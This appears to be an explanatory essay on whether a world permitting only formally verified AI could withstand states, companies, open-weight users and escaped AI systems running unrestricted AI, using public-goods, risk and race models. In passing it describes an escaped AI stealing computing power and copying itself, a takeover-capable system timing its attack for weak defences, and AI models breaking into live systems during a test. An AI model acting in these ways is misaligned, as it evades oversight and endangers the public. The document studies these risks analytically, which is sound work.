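# Whether a world that permits only verified AI can withstand actors who deploy unrestricted AI

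## What a verified-only regime promises and who could defect from it

Companies that build advanced AI models check them mostly by experiment. They run large sets of test questions, pay skilled users to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming), and fix the faults they find. These tests can reveal faults but cannot prove that none remain. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

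Some researchers want AI systems above some level of capability to run only if their developers can produce a mathematical guarantee, which outsiders can check, that the system stays within agreed limits. Such a rule creates a verified-only regime, whoever enforces it. A defector is anyone who runs AI of comparable capability without the guarantee, including actors who never accepted the rule. A defector's AI is unrestricted even if its developer took other safety measures. The dispute is over how much harm defectors could do while everyone else complied.

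### What the guarantee covers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition of a guaranteed-safe AI system, which is one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Producing that guarantee takes three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the modelled world and issues a certificate that others can audit. The world model must include every future effect that bears on the specification, and must err on the side of caution where it cannot be exact. The AI itself can stay a black box, because nothing it proposes takes effect until the verifier has approved it.

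The paper uses "guarantee" for a wide range of assurances and grades verifiers from 0 to 10. Level 0 gives no quantitative assurance. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly sophisticated tests, the most advanced of which search automatically for failures and also inspect the system's internal states. A verifier at level 6 or 7 would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and level 8 adds a figure for how much remains uncovered after a finite run. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which is zero in the case of a formal proof. At level 10, people can also read the proof. The paper counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong, but its definition also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computation. A law or treaty that demanded "guaranteed-safe AI" would therefore have to specify the level it required.

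An electricity grid makes a manageable example. Suppose an AI controller sets the output of generators and batteries. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, proposes specifications such as a floor under the voltage or a minimum number of minutes of backup power. The world model would then consist of equations linking generation, demand and voltage, together with a set W of all the weather, demand and equipment faults that the engineers allow for. A full proof would establish this:

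for every condition w in W, every point b on the grid and every time t up to T, the voltage V(b, t, w) is at least V_min.

If a full proof is not feasible, the verifier might show something weaker, for instance that the probability of any violation before time T is at most one in a million according to the model.

Both statements hold relative to the model. If a heatwave pushes demand outside W, or a transformer fails in a way that the equations omit, the certificate is still mathematically valid but no longer protects the operator. Dalrymple therefore limits the guarantee to settings that match the model, and wants operators to monitor continuously for a mismatch. Dalrymple and colleagues quantify the problem in a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a controller that provably meets its specification over n steps in the model will meet it in reality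 with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. A controller that acts once a minute takes 1,440 steps a day, so the guaranteed minimum probability for a day is about 87 per cent if ε is one in ten thousand, and about 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million. Raising either figure requires a more accurate model, because a better proof leaves ε unchanged.

Engineers have already done small versions of this. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) studied neural networks that choose generator settings to meet demand cheaply within the grid's limits. They solved an optimisation problem to find the provable worst-case violation of those limits. The worst cases were up to ten times larger than those found by conventional methods, and lay at the edges of the range of training inputs. This is a good argument for proof over testing, but the method's reach is still modest. According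 to *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), exact methods typically handle only moderately sized networks under linear constraints, and only after training has finished. *Power System CBFs* (2026) cites earlier work that verified stability and voltage limits on the IEEE 30-bus system, a standard test grid with thirty nodes, whereas a national grid can have thousands.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, narrowed the idea's scope in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She intends it for systems somewhat more capable than those that already give rogue actors significant help in causing large-scale harm, but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Within that range, she thinks the method suits power grids, supply chains and research processes, where the science is solid, but not chatbots, because natural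 language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. She does not claim that it would solve all AI risk.

Unrestricted systems below the band's lower edge, where the regime starts to constrain AI, are already useful to people who want to do harm. A defector whose AI passed the upper edge could act in ways that no compliant actor's world model includes.

Excluding chatbots raises a different problem. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, called the agenda vaporware. He complained in reply to Ammann that advocates point to well-understood closed domains when they argue that the method is feasible, but to near-future AI in general when they argue that the world needs it. Another reader asked what fraction of economically valuable work the method could cover. If the rule applied to every system above a capability threshold, it would ban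 general-purpose assistants above that threshold, and complying would mean giving up far more than the grid example suggests.

### The 2023 plan

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the most complete sketch of a verified-only world. It proposes that AI first discover useful algorithms and knowledge, then rewrite them as proof-carrying code, which is software delivered with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification. A global industry standard would then require provably compliant hardware, meaning chips and other devices that run only code with an acceptable proof. Finding such a proof may take enormous effort, but checking one is easy, so nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote it. The checker for Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python.

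"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues roughly that because a computer has a finite number of states, if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. If a proof does exist, even a superintelligent system cannot violate the property, because it cannot do what is provably impossible. The second half of that argument holds only if the proof covers the physical device that the adversary has to use.

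In Tegmark and Omohundro's bioterrorism scenario, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it, disperses it with drones and spreads its message with automated social media accounts. Their plan relies on a check at every stage. Design software would not produce a molecule without a proof of its safety, data-centre chips would not run uncertified programs, and chip factories would sell nothing without safety checks. DNA synthesis machines and drones would need proofs of safety before they operated, and social media accounts would need proof that they belonged to a human.

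If the group owns chips from before the standard, or from a factory that ignores it, the checks on design software and data centres no longer work, because an uncertified program can run on an uncertified chip. Only the checks on the synthesis machine, the drones and the media platforms remain. The plan therefore relies on a worldwide hardware standard to stop unrestricted AI from running at all, and on hardening the infrastructure it might attack so that it can do less damage if it runs anyway. Tegmark and Omohundro want both at once. Their first priorities are nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and the supply chains behind those factories.

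The two parts differ in whose consent they need. A country can harden its own grid without asking anybody, but it cannot install a proof-checker in a chip that someone else makes and uses abroad. DNA synthesisers fall somewhere between, since a laboratory in one country can make a pathogen that kills people in another. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that malicious users could not misuse an open-source system in ways that break the specifications of the hardware it must run on. The argument depends on the system having to run on that hardware, and they accept that this was not the case when they wrote, because people with malicious intent could run open-source models on any hardware they could get.

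### Systems outside the proof

A proof about one system does not cover a system that nobody submitted for proof, though it can protect against some of that system's attacks. In the grid example, the set W could include hostile conditions, such as forged sensor readings. If the proof holds with those included, an attacker whose AI forges readings within W will fail to push the voltage below its floor. But the proof represents the attacker only as a range of inputs to the controller, and no specification governs what the attacker's AI does. If that AI attacks a hospital network instead, or persuades a control-room engineer to open a breaker by hand, the controller's certificate offers no protection.

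A guarantee can therefore give society some assurance that a compliant AI will not itself cause a given harm, and sometimes that it will resist a given attack, but it cannot reduce the number of attackers. Dalrymple and colleagues concede early in their paper that technical solutions to AI safety are not sufficient unless the world implements them globally. They do not discuss the politics of doing so and refer readers to other authors.

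A company could also defect while holding a valid certificate, by submitting one system for proof and running another. Andrew Dickson, one of the critics Ammann answers, asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the machine in the proof. Ammann replies that cryptographic authentication can tie a certificate to a particular system if tamper-resistant hardware backs it up. In May 2026, her *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a research programme she directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), still listed this among the open challenges, since people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it belongs to the system in question.

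### Four kinds of defector

Rival states have the most resources of any potential defector. A large state can build data centres, direct its companies, and run a secret programme on territory that foreign inspectors cannot enter. Its intelligence services can steal models that it cannot build. A state with advanced chip factories can also ignore the hardware standard altogether, which no other kind of defector can easily do. But a state has a population, an economy and a government with something to lose, so threats and bargains can influence it.

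Rival companies can match many states in chips, researchers and money, and they have a commercial reason to skip costly checks. But they lack sovereignty, so a government can inspect them, fine them or cut off their electricity if it wants to. Tegmark and Omohundro worry about whether it will want to. They warn that the first company to build superintelligence might capture its national government, after which the distinction between a rival company and a rival state would matter little.

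The third group consists of people who use open-weight or stolen models. The developer of an open-weight model has published its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. These users don't need the money or expertise to train a frontier model. Each may have only a home computer or some rented servers, but there can be a great many of them, and most are hard to identify. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, its weights leaked within a week and spread over a file-sharing network. Someone also altered another open model into "Chaos-GPT", whose declared goal was to destroy humanity. The alteration is evidence that models are easy to change, but not that the result was dangerous.

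The amount of hardware a dangerous model needs matters a great deal for this group. Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's post, observed that the problem would be simpler if powerful AI required trillion-dollar data centres, which governments could regulate. He feared that models small enough to run on a phone might already be capable of harm. He cited results on DeepSeek's R1 model and on mathematical reasoning in small models, so the evidence supports his fear only indirectly.

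Of the possible defectors, an AI system that has escaped its operators starts with the fewest resources. It has no legal standing and no hardware of its own, so it has to steal computing power, rent it, or persuade people to provide it. Its assets are speed, technical skill and the ability to copy itself. Ammann compares such a system to autonomous malware, and adds that if it could also carry out research and improve itself, a single escape could be catastrophic. A hardware standard would hamper an escaped system more than it would hamper a state, because the system depends on other people's machines. But an escaped system is hard to deter, because it has no territory and no known owner.

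These groups can supply one another with models. A state can steal a company's model, and one reader of Ammann's post judged the leading laboratories nowhere near secure enough to stop a determined state from doing so. Compliant actors could also be a source. Ammann describes guaranteed-safe AI as a way for developers to contain a powerful system they need not trust and still get useful work from it. The untrusted model still exists, and if someone steals it or it escapes, it can run without the verifier.

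### What it would mean to withstand them

People often conflate two senses in which a verified-only world could withstand defectors. In the first, no defector can cause a sudden catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a long collapse of the power supply. In the second, compliant actors do not gradually lose wealth, military strength and political influence to defectors. Tegmark and Omohundro touch on this difference when they report the worry that advanced AI would intensify competition between human groups for wealth and power even if the immediate threats were under control.

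A regime could pass one test and fail the other. A country with verified controllers might withstand every attack on its grid and still fall steadily behind a rival whose factories and army run on faster unrestricted AI. A compliant alliance could lead the world economy for decades and then lose millions of people to a single virus. One event is enough to fail the first test, so a lone user with a sufficiently capable model matters as much as a state. The second test depends on advantages that accumulate, so states and large companies matter far more than hobbyists. An escaped system might cause a regime to fail either test, depending on whether it struck at once or spent years gathering resources.

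The two rival answers differ on whether any defectors can be tolerated. One is that safety requires universal compliance, meaning that no actor able to cause a catastrophe runs unrestricted AI. The reasoning is that the least restricted actor sets the level of safety for everyone. Tegmark and Omohundro are close to this view because they insist on global standards for what powerful hardware will run, although they also want hardened infrastructure.

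Verified AI could also protect society well enough to make a few defectors tolerable. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for the ARIA programme, hoped that in less than fifteen years verified AI would defend humanity against rogue AIs well enough to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He expected that a credible demonstration would make it rational for the major players to cooperate and to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, and he did not mean the defence as a substitute for agreement between governments.

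The programme has since moved further towards hardening. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general AI was enabling more actors to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, and that protecting the public would partly mean hardening critical systems with verified software. Six months later, Ammann wrote that timely international consensus on verified deployment had become less likely, and that the programme would concentrate on societal resilience instead. This was a judgement about politics, and it does not establish how many defectors, or what kinds, a hardened society could withstand.

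## Whether safety is set by the least restricted actor

The case for universal compliance comes down to the claim that guaranteed-safe AI is only as safe as its least restricted competitor. Suppose nineteen laboratories verify everything they run and a twentieth verifies nothing. If the claim is right, the nineteen have wasted their effort, because the twentieth can still help someone start a pandemic or lose control of its own system. Only some shared goods work like this, and economists have a standard way of identifying them.

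### Three ways to add up contributions

A shared good, or public good, benefits everyone in a group, including people who contributed nothing. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer questioned the usual assumption that the amount of such a good equals the total of what people put in, and described two alternatives. If x1 to xn are the contributions of n people, and X is the amount that everyone enjoys, the possible rules are:

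- Sum: X = x1 + x2 + … + xn. Neighbours pay into a fund for a playground, and each pound counts equally whoever gives it.
- Weakest link: X = min(x1, x2, …, xn). The residents of a block of flats share a street door, and a burglar gets in if one of them leaves it open, however careful the others are.
- Best shot: X = max(x1, x2, …, xn). A group of walkers lost on a mountain needs to call for help, and one phone with a signal is enough.

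If three actors contribute 2, 6 and 10, everyone enjoys 18 under the sum, 2 under the weakest link and 10 under the best shot. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his own article, Hirshleifer (1985) covered the cases in between by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. Equal weights of 1 give the sum. A weight of 1 on the smallest contribution and 0 on the rest gives the weakest link. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the same three actors would produce 7.5, and a little extra care from the least careful would add four times as much as the same amount from the most careful. Cornes (2007) calls these intermediate goods "weaker-link".

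The weakest-link formula gives the wrong answer for AI if taken literally. People already run small open-weight models with no restrictions, so the smallest contribution to safety is zero, and the formula would put the whole world's safety at zero too. The claim makes sense only if the minimum is taken over actors who could cause a catastrophe. Whether an actor could do so depends on how capable their AI is and how well everyone else has protected the targets, so better protection can remove an actor from this group even if nothing about the actor changes.

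Some protective work also follows the best-shot rule. If one compliant laboratory finds a flaw in widely used software and publishes a repair, nobody else needs to find it. Installing the repair is closer to a sum if each unrepaired machine is a separate small loss, and closer to a weakest link if one unrepaired machine lets an attacker into a whole network.

The rule also affects how much people choose to contribute. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, analyzed this for computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's effort. Under the sum or the best shot, the person who gains most relative to the cost does all the work and the others free-ride. Under the weakest link, nobody can free-ride, but nobody gains by doing more than the least willing person, who therefore sets the level for all. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest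 Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory in experiments and found, as predicted, the least free-riding under the weakest link and the most under the best shot.

An actor who believes that its own lapse would ruin everyone, itself included, has a reason to comply, which is mildly encouraging for a verified-only regime. But Varian showed that if effort is more burdensome for some people than for others, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more people join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the effort very burdensome. If each of twenty actors independently had a 95 per cent chance of finding compliance worthwhile, all twenty would comply only about 36 per cent of the time. These results also assume that everyone wants the shared good, such as biosecurity, so they don't apply to someone who wants a pandemic.

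### The case that one builder is enough

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues for a version of the weakest-link view. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and the claim is limited to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. Developers create today's systems by training them, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting drives to be only loosely connected to what the operators intended. They conclude that a vastly superhuman system of this kind would kill everyone, whoever built it.

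Yudkowsky had made the same argument in a March 2023 TIME article. He thought a sufficiently intelligent AI would not stay confined to computers for long because it could, for example, email DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order. A government could secure that laboratory, but this would help only if the AI could not find another route.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not want to wait for proof that AI is safe. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the book's website, they say that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because it might rest on a mistaken account of how the world works. Their example is the rowhammer attack on computer memory. A mathematician could prove from the circuit diagram that a program cannot alter a particular memory cell. But if the program switches the neighbouring cells on and off very rapidly, electromagnetic interference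 can alter the cell anyway. A verified-only regime that certified superintelligence would therefore not reassure them even if everyone complied, since one mistaken certificate could be fatal. Ammann's narrower version of the idea avoids this objection because it does not extend to AI that powerful.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the same website, accepts that some states might be reckless enough to go ahead even if most understood the danger, and calls for an enforced international ban for that reason. The argument assumes that a superintelligence built with present methods would act against humanity, and that nothing anyone else had built could stop it. Nobody has built such a system, so the evidence for both assumptions is indirect. People who accept the first can still reject the second. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, for example, thinks humanity could survive an unaligned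 superintelligence.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion without assuming anything about an AI's goals. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He answers that many cities would have been destroyed, because any group of millions includes some people who would destroy one out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

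Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people and governments have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

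Two of Bostrom's cases show when safety is set by the least restricted actor. In both, five semi-skilled people need a year to make a weapon. If the weapon is a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive and the technology might not threaten civilisation as a whole. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions from one release, he expects civilisation to be destroyed within a few years. The two cases involve the same difficulty and the same number of people willing to try, and differ only in the damage from one success.

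Bostrom says that in the pathogen case, even one state that failed to control its citizens would be unacceptable. For harms that build up from many small contributions, such as carbon emissions, he thinks it is tolerable for a few polluters to escape control. His hypothesis therefore does not imply that every dangerous technology needs universal compliance. He also allows that a period of vulnerability can end when protective technology becomes affordable, but warns that for some weapons no such protection may be possible.

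He doubts that merely reducing the number of dangerous people would help much. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from easily used weapons of mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person or many thousands, so each order of magnitude deserves roughly equal probability. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is a tenth of a range spanning three orders and a twentieth of one spanning six. The estimate depends on the assumption of equal probability, and would be too low if the number of people needed were known to be close to the number who exist.

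### How the most optimistic actor decides for everyone

Defectors need not be malicious. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for the world, each of whom could take some irreversible step alone. In one of their examples, any of twenty advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide the risks are too great, but the twentieth disagrees and releases them.

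In their model each agent estimates the value of the step, and each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the step is in fact harmful, let p be the chance that a given agent wrongly judges it beneficial. With N agents whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that agents' errors in estimating the value of a step follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the step's true value is −1. A single agent then goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four agents and about 97 per cent with twenty, because the highest estimate determines whether the step is taken, even if the group's average estimate is accurate.

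A government or company that sincerely believes its unrestricted AI to be safe is in this position. If nineteen others have looked at similar evidence and held back, it should take their restraint as a sign that its own estimate is too high. Bostrom and his colleagues calculate how much more cautious such agents should be. In one example, the estimate needed to justify acting rises from anything above zero for a lone agent to 0.54 for each of two agents and 1 for each of four. This advice is useful only to agents who share an aim and know that others face the same choice, so it doesn't apply to a terrorist or to a state that wants an advantage over its rivals.

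The unilateralist's curse can also keep states from adopting a remedy. If an agreement takes effect only once every state has ratified it, the most pessimistic government can block it even if it would benefit them all. Bostrom and his colleagues treat this as the same problem, except that one actor prevents a joint action instead of acting alone.

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that even the 2016 paper concedes that history does not support its case for restraint. This is a fair objection to a general rule against acting alone, since a person who ignores a mistaken consensus can do a great deal of good. But a good average record offers little reassurance where one mistake could kill millions, because the benefits of earlier unilateral acts would not make up for those deaths.

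### A simple model of the risk

The same formula can represent deliberate attacks. Suppose that there are N defectors. In any year each has a probability a of attempting a catastrophic attack, and each attempt has a probability s of succeeding. One defector then causes a catastrophe in a given year with probability a × s, and does not with probability 1 − as. Over T years there are N × T such chances. If they are all independent, the probability that none leads to a catastrophe is (1 − as)^(NT), so the risk of at least one is:

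1 − (1 − as)^(NT)

The figures below use *a* = 1 per cent and *T* = 10 years. All the inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured *a* or *s* for attacks of this kind.

| Defectors (N) | Chance that an attempt succeeds (s) | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | about 63% |
| 20 | 0.01 | about 2% |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | about 86% |
| 2,000 | 0.00005 | about 1% |

Compliance lowers N, the number of defectors, and hardening lowers s, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The risk depends on their product. With twenty defectors, cutting s fiftyfold, from 0.5 to 0.01, turns a probable catastrophe into an unlikely one. But if the number of defectors then grows fiftyfold, to 1,000, the risk returns to about 63 per cent. At 2,000, it is higher than it was before hardening. To hold the risk at about 1 per cent with 2,000 defectors, defenders would have to stop all but one attempt in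 20,000.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses threat, vulnerability and consequence as its working model of risk. In those terms, N and a describe the threat, and s describes the vulnerability. The formula holds the consequence fixed by treating every successful attack as a catastrophe. Stockpiling vaccines might reduce the deaths from a successful attack without changing s, but the formula would not reflect this unless the attack stopped being catastrophic.

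Both views in the dispute fit the formula with different inputs. When the risk is small, it is close to N × a × s × T, so safety behaves like a sum, with each extra defector adding about the same risk. Removing ten of the twenty defectors in the second row halves the risk from about 2 to 1 per cent. But if a and s were both 0.9, a single defector would have an 81 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, and removing half of a large group would barely reduce the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect put a and s near 1 for any superintelligence built with present methods. Someone who thinks a few defectors are tolerable must believe that at least one of those numbers is small and will stay small as AI improves.

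If s were zero, N would not matter. Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, wants s to be zero for harms such as a designer pandemic or a nuclear war started by hackers. But an attacker can choose where to attack. If verified software reduced the chance of a successful intrusion to one in a million, but one in five attempts to deceive an engineer still worked, a well-informed attacker would try to deceive the engineer, and s would be 0.2.

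The weakest-link problem therefore also applies to targets. According to *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, the failure of any one component may be enough to disable a whole computer network, power grid or pipeline system. Engineers can sometimes change this by adding redundancy. If a hospital has three backup generators and any one of them can run its essential equipment, its backup power depends on the best shot rather than the weakest link. If each generator has a one in ten chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. But an attacker who finds a fault common to all three can still disable them at once.

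In practice N and s also affect each other. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosted data sets used in the test. ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem* concludes that the defenders were worse equipped than the attackers, because the AI systems best suited to defence were unreleased or open only to approved organisations. A rule that denies powerful AI to potential defectors can therefore raise s if it also denies it to the people who protect the targets. The break-in also shows that the variable a should include attacks that no human ordered.

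The alternative, restricting access more tightly, may no longer be available for some capabilities. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a joint warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies as an admission that governments cannot confine AI's offensive cyber capabilities to benign actors, and agrees with them. If they are right, N is already high for cyberattacks, and lowering s is the main option left. This does not mean that N is high for attacks able to kill millions.

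### Where the model fails

The formula treats attempts as independent, but real ones are not. Uren's article, first published in the newsletter Seriously Risky Business, describes a hacker who used two commercial AI models to break into at least fourteen companies in partly automated attacks. The same person carried out all of these break-ins with the same tools, so they were not separate draws from a population of attackers.

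Dependence between attempts can raise or lower the risk. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that all defences share a hidden flaw that lets every attempt succeed, and that every attempt fails if there is no such flaw. The average value of s is still 0.01, but with 2,000 defectors the ten-year risk is about 1 per cent instead of 86, because all attempts succeed or fail together. If the flaw exists, about 200 attempts would succeed over the decade unless somebody repaired it after the first. Imitation raises the risk. One attacker may learn from another's failure, and a published method can turn one capable defector into thousands. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack in his thought experiment, the idea would occur to many more people, so the value of a would also rise.

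The value of s is also not a fixed property of the defences. In a model in Varian's paper, the chance of failure depends on the difference between the defender's effort and the attacker's. If effort is less of a burden for the defender, relative to what is at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter attacks. If it is less of a burden for the attacker, the defender has to make as much effort as possible and still faces attacks. AI changes this burden for both sides. If hardening had brought s down to 0.01, and the defectors' next generation of AI pushed it back up to 0.1, the risk from twenty defectors would rise from about 2 to 18 per cent even if no one else defected.

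Defectors also differ in how much risk they add. Suppose that nineteen of the twenty have an s of 0.01 and one, perhaps a state with its own data centres, has an s of 0.5. The ten-year risk is then about 7 per cent, and the state accounts for about 5 points of it. Bringing the state into compliance would reduce the risk far more than bringing in any one of the others. The number of defectors is therefore a poor measure of danger. So is how few restrictions the least restricted defector has, because that defector may be a hobbyist with a weak model.

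An AI system that could take control of the world would need to succeed only once. After most disasters the survivors can investigate, repair the weakness and lower s before the next attempt, but after a takeover there might be nobody able to do so. The risk therefore has to be measured over much longer than ten years. With twenty defectors and an s of 0.01, it is 2 per cent over a decade but 18 per cent over a century, if nothing else changes.

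Such a system could also choose when to attack. The formula multiplies an average rate of attempts by an average chance of success, as if attackers struck at random. A patient system would wait until s was high, so the attempts that took place would be the ones most likely to work. Years without an attack would then be weak evidence that a was small.

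## Why actors would leave the regime

The risk formula takes the number of defectors as given, but each developer decides whether to become one. Compliance takes money and time and may reduce capability, a burden researchers call the safety tax. A developer's willingness to bear it depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do, so researchers usually study the decision as a game.

### Two developers

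Suppose two developers each choose between running only verified AI and running unrestricted AI. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 4. If both defect, each gets 2, because neither gains an advantage and the world is more dangerous. If only one defects, it gets 5 for its faster progress and the other gets 0.

Each developer in this game does better by defecting, whatever its rival does. Defecting brings 5 instead of 4 if the rival complies, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival defects. Both developers therefore defect and get 2 each, although both would get 4 by complying. Trust does not solve this prisoner's dilemma, because a developer would defect even if it were certain that its rival would comply.

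Now suppose that a lone defector gets only 3, perhaps because customers avoid uncertified AI. If the rival complies with probability p, complying is worth 4p on average and defecting is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Complying is at least as good if p is 2/3 or more. Two developers who trust each other that much can both comply, and neither has a reason to change course. But if they distrust each other, they will both defect, and that outcome is just as stable.

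Hardening helps a developer that complies alone. If its country's software and power grid can resist attack, a rival's unrestricted AI does less damage, and the developer's payoff might rise from 0 to 1.5. Complying is then worth 1.5 + 2.5p, and the threshold falls to 1/3, so a developer could do better by complying even if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to cheat.

| Lone defector gets | Lone complier gets | When complying pays |
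|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | never |
| 3 | 0 | if p is at least 2/3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | if p is at least 1/3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | if p is at most 1/3 |

The last row shows what can happen if hardening makes a rival's defection much easier to survive but defection stays lucrative. A developer that expects its rival to defect does better by complying (2.5 rather than 2), and one that expects its rival to comply does better by defecting (5 rather than 4). The likely result is that one developer defects and the other complies.

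The threshold matters more when there are many developers. Suppose there are twenty, and a complier gets the lone complier's payoff if even one of the other nineteen defects. If each of the nineteen independently has a 95 per cent chance of complying, the chance that they all comply is only about 38 per cent. A developer that needs that chance to be 2/3 would defect, while one that needs 1/3 would still comply.

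### Five things that favour cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed the same game with letters in place of numbers. All three worked at OpenAI. They identified five factors that make it more likely that companies will cooperate on safety:

- High trust: each company expects the others to cooperate, so p is high.
- Shared upside: mutual cooperation pays well (the 4 in the example).
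- Low exposure: a company that cooperates alone loses little (the 0 or 1.5).
- Low advantage: a company that defects alone gains little (the 5 or 3).
- Shared downside: everyone does badly if everyone defects (the 2).

Each factor can substitute for some of the others. In the second row of the table, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2 if mutual compliance is worth 5 instead of 4, or if mutual defection is worth 1 instead of 2. Convincing developers that an all-out race would be disastrous could therefore do as much good as increasing the rewards of cooperation.

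Drug companies gain a great deal from reaching the market early, but they do not race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and her co-authors attribute this to regulators, courts and customers, who penalize the companies for their failures. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI, because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and a company whose model could cause a catastrophe has no reason to worry about damages beyond what it could pay.

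Askell and colleagues' examples of industries that police themselves suggest that goodwill is not enough. The American nuclear industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme. They suggest this may be because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties.

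The analysis describes a pessimistic scenario in which companies care only about profit and the first to market gains at least a moderate advantage. The second assumption may be wrong, because a company that arrives late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that is worth more than being first, a company that defects alone gains less, and the pressure to skip verification weakens.

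### Races

The payoffs so far are made up, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives the incentive to cut corners on safety from a model of a race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

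The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, lowering its safety only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if that value is above 1.

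The model has two other versions, in which each team knows its own capability or everyone's. With μ = 2, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous. So do more teams, although extra teams can reduce the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities also raises the risk. If everyone knows the standings, the leader needs only enough speed to discourage the second-place team, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity. At maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent with a lead of 0.8 and 80 per cent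 with a lead of 0.2.

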